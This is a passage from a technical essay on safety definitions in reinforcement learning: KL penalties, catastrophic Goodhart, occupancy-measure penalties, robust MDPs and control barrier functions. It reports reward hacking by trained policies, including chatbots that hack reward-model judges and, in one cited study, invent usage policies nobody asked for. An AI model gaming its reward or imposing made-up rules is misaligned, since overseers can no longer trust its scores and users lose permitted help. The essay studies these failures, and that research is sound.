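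With more extreme errors, the model can get the same gain with less divergence. If the tail is a power law in which errors 1,000 times as large are a million times as rare, errors above 10⁹ have a probability of one in 10¹⁸. By producing one of these in every million responses, the model again gains about 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues proved that for every heavy-tailed reward, however small the permitted divergence and however high the target, some policy reaches the target within the limit. With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain. For a normally distributed reward, a divergence of 0.02 can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

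In the example, 999 responses out of 1,000 are the same as before, so a huge rise in reward can leave the true value no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the true value has light tails, a small divergence keeps its average close to the reference model's. But harm can have heavy tails too. If the one changed response in 1,000 does a million points of harm, average harm rises by 1,000 points, even though the divergence is only 0.02.

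A limit on KL can also be far too strict. If a model opened every answer with a harmless greeting that the reference model used once in a million answers, its divergence would be at least ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, about 700 times that of the model with rare disasters. A limit on KL therefore doesn't match the intended notion of staying close to acceptable behavior, since it can allow rare disasters while ruling out harmless changes.

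The theorem for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weight falls toward zero. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their counterexample, the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality. (The paper gives the limit of the average true value as 0, but it is 1, because a better response needs a smaller error to reach the same score.)

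Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot were roughly normally distributed, so they looked light-tailed. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for inputs with extreme scores. A chatbot that produced, 1% of the time, the highest-scoring input they found would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

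This suggests that the worst case doesn't apply to these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Training might also miss such outputs where they exist. A sample of ten million responses from the reference model has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including an output with a probability of one in 10¹². Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, but the cap can also misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose reward would stay the same however far a gain or loss went beyond the cap.

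### Comparing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which serves as the reference model. A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a highway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the automated cars were trained to maximize it, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

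An action penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, but small differences in choices can lead to very different situations. Suppose the base policy leaves a safe region with a probability of 0.001 at each step, the trained policy leaves with a probability of 0.002, and neither returns. The KL divergence per step is only about 0.0004. But after 1,000 steps, the chance of having left is 63% for the base policy and 86% for the trained one. Small differences also added up in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy had similar action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

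Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in each situation taking each action. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}\right] - 1,$$

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. This averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it reacts much more strongly when something rare becomes common. For the output that went from one in 10¹² to one in 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. Chi-squared is never smaller than KL, so a limit on chi-squared is a conservative approximation of the same limit on KL.

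It also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. If the trained policy never enters a situation that the base policy never enters, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities, including KL, can give such a guarantee in general. But their own bound can't always be raised above zero, even when a better policy exists, and r is hard to know without access to the true reward.

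They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political backlash against them. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one was the proxy.

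| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |
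| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. A KL penalty on actions prevented nearly all of this damage, but it gave almost no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

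The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. On the chatbot task, the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The best result on the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on occupancy that counted situations but not actions. All these figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would have to guess the weight, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

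### What the alternative costs

Unlike token probabilities, occupancy measures can't be read directly from a neural network, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ by training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the trained policy's experiences from the base policy's. If a situation and action occur three times as often under the trained policy, a perfect discriminator outputs ln 3. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty based on this output from the reward. In each round, it runs the current policy and the base policy the same number of times, updates the discriminator, and then updates the current policy. Running the base policy doubles the experience the algorithm has to collect, and errors in the discriminator can invalidate the guarantee.

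A chatbot that answers a single prompt doesn't influence which prompt it gets. Comparing its responses is therefore the same as comparing occupancy measures, so chi-squared needs only the token probabilities that KL already uses. Chi-squared is harder to estimate, though. If each of 500 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20,000 times as likely, while the logarithm of that ratio is only 9.9. A few responses with enormous ratios can dominate the average used to estimate chi-squared.

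Action penalties and occupancy-measure penalties can differ when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then affect its later inputs. Occupancy-measure penalties take more work to apply, which is a plausible reason for developers to keep using action penalties for such agents.

### How far current training relies on KL

Developers had reason to doubt the KL penalty early on. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), one reward model supplied the true scores and another was the proxy. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance. The 2022 paper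 warns that its result may be sensitive to the training settings, which might explain the disagreement.

KL penalties are still common, but they are no longer standard in every kind of training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes them as common practice for stabilizing training, keeping text fluent and limiting reward hacking. But developers of reasoning models now often use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. Of the projects that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares on this point, six trained without a KL penalty and two kept it, and both groups reported good results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of two more recent open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo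 3, also left it out.

The main reason seems to be performance. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the only direct comparison among the six projects. In the second stage of training, a penalty with a weight of only 0.001 pulled the model back toward the reference model, and its score on competition mathematics hardly improved. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Checking answers exactly also leaves less reward error to guard against. None of these developers replaced KL with a stricter measure of distance, so their choices are weak evidence of whether convenience had kept KL in use.

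Dropping the penalty has had mixed results. In the training curves in *Olmo 3* (2025), the model moved steadily away from its reference while its rewards mostly rose. That shows stable training, but rising rewards can't rule out reward hacking. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found a problem even with checkable rewards. They took a mathematics model at its best point and continued training with different penalty weights:

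| KL weight | Result on new problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | Got worse immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | Got worse after a delay |
| 1 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

The reward was correct in all these runs. The model had learned shortcuts that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the direction in which the KL divergence is measured. This direction penalizes the trained model for writing what the reference model rarely writes, but much less for abandoning what the reference model often writes. If the reference model uses ten methods equally often and the trained model keeps only one, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. In the opposite direction, it would be infinite. They included a correct solution from the reference model in every group of training responses, which kept the older methods in use.

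Some developers also penalize KL divergence from a recent version of the model being trained, which limits how fast the model changes but not how much it can eventually change. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty of this kind made a standard algorithm's errors increase during training when rewards were sparse. This is evidence that the penalty helps keep training stable, but not that it prevents reward hacking.

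Learned rewards remain the harder case, because a program can't check whether a poem is good or advice is kind. Liu, Yu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default after finding that it didn't improve results. Their chatbots readily hacked judges that gave a score without reasoning first, and training against the stronger judges that did reason led to the invented usage policies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied counseling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They found that training on a reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. They had a language model read the responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and a judge then applied these penalties to every response. This allowed longer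 training and gave better final results. Unlike the KL penalty, such penalties can leave harmless changes alone, but they work only for habits that the language model notices.

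## Convenient definitions that are stricter than intended

A limit on KL divergence can be too lax or too strict for what developers want. Other convenient definitions err only on the strict side, at least relative to the mathematical model they start from. Examples include replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint and limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, which relies on the union bound. Definitions also err on the strict side when planners allow for uncertainty about their environment and when control engineers build safety filters for cars and robots. However, people can lose some of this strictness when they apply the definitions.

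### An adversary who can change the wind

Designers usually estimate the probability of each next state from data. Iyengar (2002) warns in *Robust dynamic programming* that a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities can perform much worse than expected. Robust planning tries to prevent this. The designer collects all the probabilities consistent with the data into an uncertainty set, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

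The search is easy under an assumption called rectangularity. An imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, and no choice restricts any other. The lowest worst-case cost from a state s is then

$$V(s) = \min_a\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big(c(s,a,s') + V(s')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities for that state and action. This is the usual step-by-step rule with one extra maximization. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, say that it adds robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests, robust planning took a little under twice as long as ordinary planning with 500 states, and almost five times as long with 2,000.

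Suppose a drone has to cross state 1 and then state 2. A north wind adds a penalty of 10 in state 1 and none in state 2, and a south wind does the reverse. The wind's direction is unknown but doesn't change during the flight.

| Wind in state 1 | Wind in state 2 | Total cost | Possible with one wind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 10 | yes |
| south | south | 10 | yes |
| north | south | 20 | no |
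| south | north | 0 | no |

The drone's penalty is certain to be 10, but the rectangular adversary can change the wind between the two states, so the planner reports a worst case of 20. If the operator's limit is 15, the planner rejects a safe route. If another route has a penalty of 12 in any wind, the planner chooses that one instead. Rectangularity only gives the adversary more options, so it can never lower the worst-case penalty. The rectangular requirement is therefore a conservative approximation of the requirement with a single wind.

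Iyengar, who introduced the rectangularity assumption to robust planning, admitted that it is "not always appropriate" and gave an example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 whatever the proportions. But rectangularity lets the adversary use a different urn for each step. It can use an urn without blue balls for the chance that the ball isn't green, which is then 1/3, and an urn with 60 blue balls for the chance that a ball that isn't green is red, which is also 1/3. The worst-case chance of red is then 1/9, which no single urn could produce.

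The assumption is sometimes realistic. Iyengar suggests that it may suit road networks better than data networks, because road conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction, whereas messages in a data network return much sooner.

Iyengar adopted rectangularity because the main results of dynamic programming depend on it, a clear case of convenience shaping a definition. A planner can also adopt the assumption without noticing. Iyengar complained that Nilim and El Ghaoui had written a similar equation without discussing the assumption behind it.

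### What happens without the assumption

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is NP-hard too.

A proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows why the worst case can be hard to calculate. The adversary controls movement among n points joined by one-way links, and the agent earns a reward at every return to the starting point. The probabilities of moving into each point must add up to 1, like the probabilities of moving out of it. This rule ties the points together and limits the average time between returns to at most n steps. Because later rewards count for less, the adversary does best if every return takes exactly n steps, which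 is possible only if some route visits every point once before coming back. Calculating the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a route exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Grand-Clément also shows that the step-by-step equation gives the correct worst case for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the adversary can choose separately in each state. This condition applies to the uncertainty set after the planner adds all mixtures of its members. A planner who wants the equation to work in every case therefore has to accept this stronger adversary, and with it a stricter definition of safety.

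### Attempts to loosen it

One weaker version lets the adversary choose once per state, for all actions together, instead of once for each state and action. This helps in some problems, but the drone's worst case is still 20.

Another version builds every transition probability from a few unknown factors, mixed in known proportions. If rewards depend on the next state, calculating the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found the proof with ChatGPT. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the calculation is easy because the worst choice for each factor is the same in every state. The adversary therefore gains nothing from choosing separately for each state, and every policy gets the same worst-case value as it would under full rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes that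 such sets "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance".

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead limits how many times the system can depart from its normal behavior. If a storm adds 10 to the cost of a step and a ten-step route can meet at most two storms, the worst case is an extra 20 rather than 100. The planner includes the number of past departures in the state, much as Sauté RL includes the remaining budget. Grand-Clément objects that the agent may not know this number, because it sees which state it reached but not the probabilities behind the transition.

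A later extension, k-rectangularity, lets the planner track other facts about the adversary's past choices. For the drone, the extra fact would be whether the wind is north, south or still unknown, and the planner would compute the correct worst case of 10. This works as long as the number of possible facts stays small.

Some researchers work directly with sets that aren't rectangular. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) presents the first complete method with a guarantee of finding the best policy, and notes that the sets that make the best use of data often aren't rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that this approach requires significant computation, but also describes a special family of linked sets for which the worst case can be calculated in polynomial time.

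The most practical improvement may be to keep the rectangular adversary but narrow the range of probabilities it can choose from. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker consider a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of successful contact is a known combination of the two channels' unknown reliabilities. Suppose the data place one reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other between 0.6 and 0.7. If the chance of contact at some position is the average of the two, it must be between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. For an unvisited position, a method that treated this chance as unrelated to the others would have to allow anything from 0 to 1.

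Schnitzer and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 100,000 simulated runs per task. For each approach, the table gives the range guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to contain the value of the best policy. The first approach pools data for transitions with exactly the same formula but otherwise treats transitions as independent.

| Task | Independent | Linked | Time, independent | Time, linked |
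|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (chance of success) | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 4 s | 6 s |
| Mars rover (chance of success) | 0 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.52 | 92 s | 115 s |
| Betting game (money) | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 3 s | 8 s |
| Largest parallel betting game (money) | 13 to 110 | none within 2 hours | 21 s | over 2 hours |

The rover's true chance of success is about 0.50. If the planner treats transitions as independent, it can't guarantee any chance of success, but if it accounts for the links between them, it can guarantee 0.49 with 25% more computing time. Most of the excess strictness in this task therefore came from ignoring known links, which wasn't necessary to keep the problem tractable. The game in the last row shows the method's limit, because it has 185,209 different formulas and the method has to solve two linear programs for each.

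Linking transitions is safe only if the links are real. If the wind can turn between the two states, a planner who assumes a single wind will guarantee a cost of 10 when the actual cost may be 20. Schnitzer and colleagues' method partially checks for this, because sometimes no pair of reliabilities fits all the data. If the links are correct, the probability of this is at most 0.1%, so when it happens, it is good evidence that they are wrong.

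### Checking one action at a time

Control engineers often want a machine to stay out of danger at all times. Like the vehicle in the opening section that must not hit a wall, it has to remain in states from which it can still avoid the danger.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, express this as a condition on the current action. The engineer supplies a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in a chosen set of states and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the condition on an action u in state x is

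$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so the machine never leaves. The engineer has to show that every state in the set has at least one action that meets the condition.

A safety filter can then take the action that a driver or planner wants and find the closest action that meets the condition. For many machines, $\dot h$ is linear in the action, so the filter minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, and it is small enough to solve while the machine is moving. Ames and colleagues had cars in mind and wanted to combine safety conditions and performance goals in real time, so ease of optimization was part of the purpose.

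The vehicle approaching the wall can brake at up to 5 meters per second squared and needs 10 meters to stop from 10 meters per second. Suppose an engineer uses a two-second rule for speeds up to 10 meters per second: h = d − 2v, where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed. Braking at a rate b changes h at a rate of 2b − v. With α = 1, the condition becomes

$$b \ \ge\ \frac{3v-d}{2}.$$

At 10 meters per second and 24 meters from the wall, the car must brake at 3 meters per second squared or more. If the planner commands coasting, the filter overrides it and brakes at 3. If the planner commands braking at 4, the filter does nothing.

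This keeps the car safe, but the certified set is much smaller than the true safe set. At 5 meters from the wall, the rule allows a speed of 2.5 meters per second, although the car could stop in time from 7. A better barrier function, d − v²/10, would certify every safe state, so the excess strictness comes from the choice of h, not from checking one action at a time. The best h for a car and a wall is a short formula, but there may be no known short formula for a robot with dozens of moving parts.

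The guarantee also depends on how accurately the equations of motion describe the car. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it would need 25 meters to stop from 10 meters per second, so the two-second rule would be too lax. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how much error in these equations the method can tolerate.

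### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest set of states that the machine can be guaranteed to stay in under any disturbance within stated bounds, without anyone having to guess a barrier function. It works backward from the collisions to find every state from which avoiding one can't be guaranteed. The remaining states form the set.

The usual method solves an equation at every point on a grid of the variables' values. With 100 values per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, a machine with six variables needs a trillion, and one with ten needs 10²⁰. A tutorial overview, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), says this growth makes direct use of the method intractable in most cases. Engineers therefore have a strong computational reason to accept a smaller certified set.

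Even the largest set can be smaller than it needs to be, because the calculation is a form of dynamic programming against an opponent who can change the disturbance at every moment. If the wind is unknown but steady, the drone's problem recurs, and the method may reject some safe states.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the solution for larger systems. This avoids the grid, but the network's boundary for the safe set can be wrong, so the set needs a separate check.

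### How the strictness gets lost

Learned barrier functions have the same weakness. When an engineer trains a network to serve as h, training tests the condition only at sampled states. Suppose the car moves at up to 5 meters per second in every sample, and the network learns that one meter of distance for each meter per second of speed is enough. The condition holds at every sample, because the car never has to brake harder than its limit of 5 meters per second squared. But at 15 meters per second, the learned rule allows a distance of 15 meters, and the car needs 22.5 to stop. Until someone verifies the condition over the whole set, the function is only a surrogate for a barrier.

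A second weakness appears when no action meets the condition. If a box falls onto the road 12 meters ahead of a car moving at 10 meters per second, the two-second rule requires braking at 9, which is impossible. To keep the program solvable, the engineer can add a slack variable σ, which measures how far the action falls short of the condition, and charge for it:

$$\min_{b,\,\sigma}\ (b-b_{\text{wanted}})^2 + k\,\sigma^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2b - v \ \ge\ -(d-2v) - \sigma, \qquad 0\le b\le 5 .$$

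This replaces the hard limit with a penalty of fixed weight k. If the planner commands coasting and k is 0.1, the car brakes at about 2.6 and hits the box at about 6 meters per second. Full braking would have stopped it with 2 meters to spare. The slack was necessary because the certified set was too small, but it also allowed a solution in which the car drives more smoothly and crashes. An engineer could avoid this by switching to full braking whenever the program has no solution.

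Robust planning can lose its guarantee if the uncertainty set is too small to contain the true probabilities. Iyengar recommends using the data to choose a size that makes the set contain them with a stated confidence. The policy's worst-case value is then a lower bound on its true value with at least that confidence. In Iyengar's small tests, policies built for 95% confidence gave up about 15% of the reward when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but earned more than 2.5 times as much as ordinary policies under the worst probabilities in the set.

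A designer who dislikes the 15% loss can shrink the set until it disappears, but the confidence level disappears with it. Recent experiments treat the size, or radius, as a setting to tune:

- *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) recommends a radius at which performance stops improving, about 0.4 to 0.6 in a pole-balancing task. On the scale it uses, an adversary with a radius of 0.4 can move up to 40% of the probability at every step.
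- *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a simulated hopping robot with radii from 1 to 50 on a different scale. A small radius was enough when the test noise was low, but with four times as much noise the robot did better with a radius of 20 or 50.
- *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) tested a coordination game after a large change in its transition probabilities. The average return was 0.037 with a radius of zero, 0.214 with 0.1 and 0.254 with 0.2. Larger radii made little further difference.

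In all three cases, too small a radius hurt performance under disturbance, so tuning led to larger sets. This result depended on testing with disturbances. In the coordination game, larger sets also lowered performance under normal conditions, so a designer who tested only under those conditions would have a reason to shrink the set to nothing.
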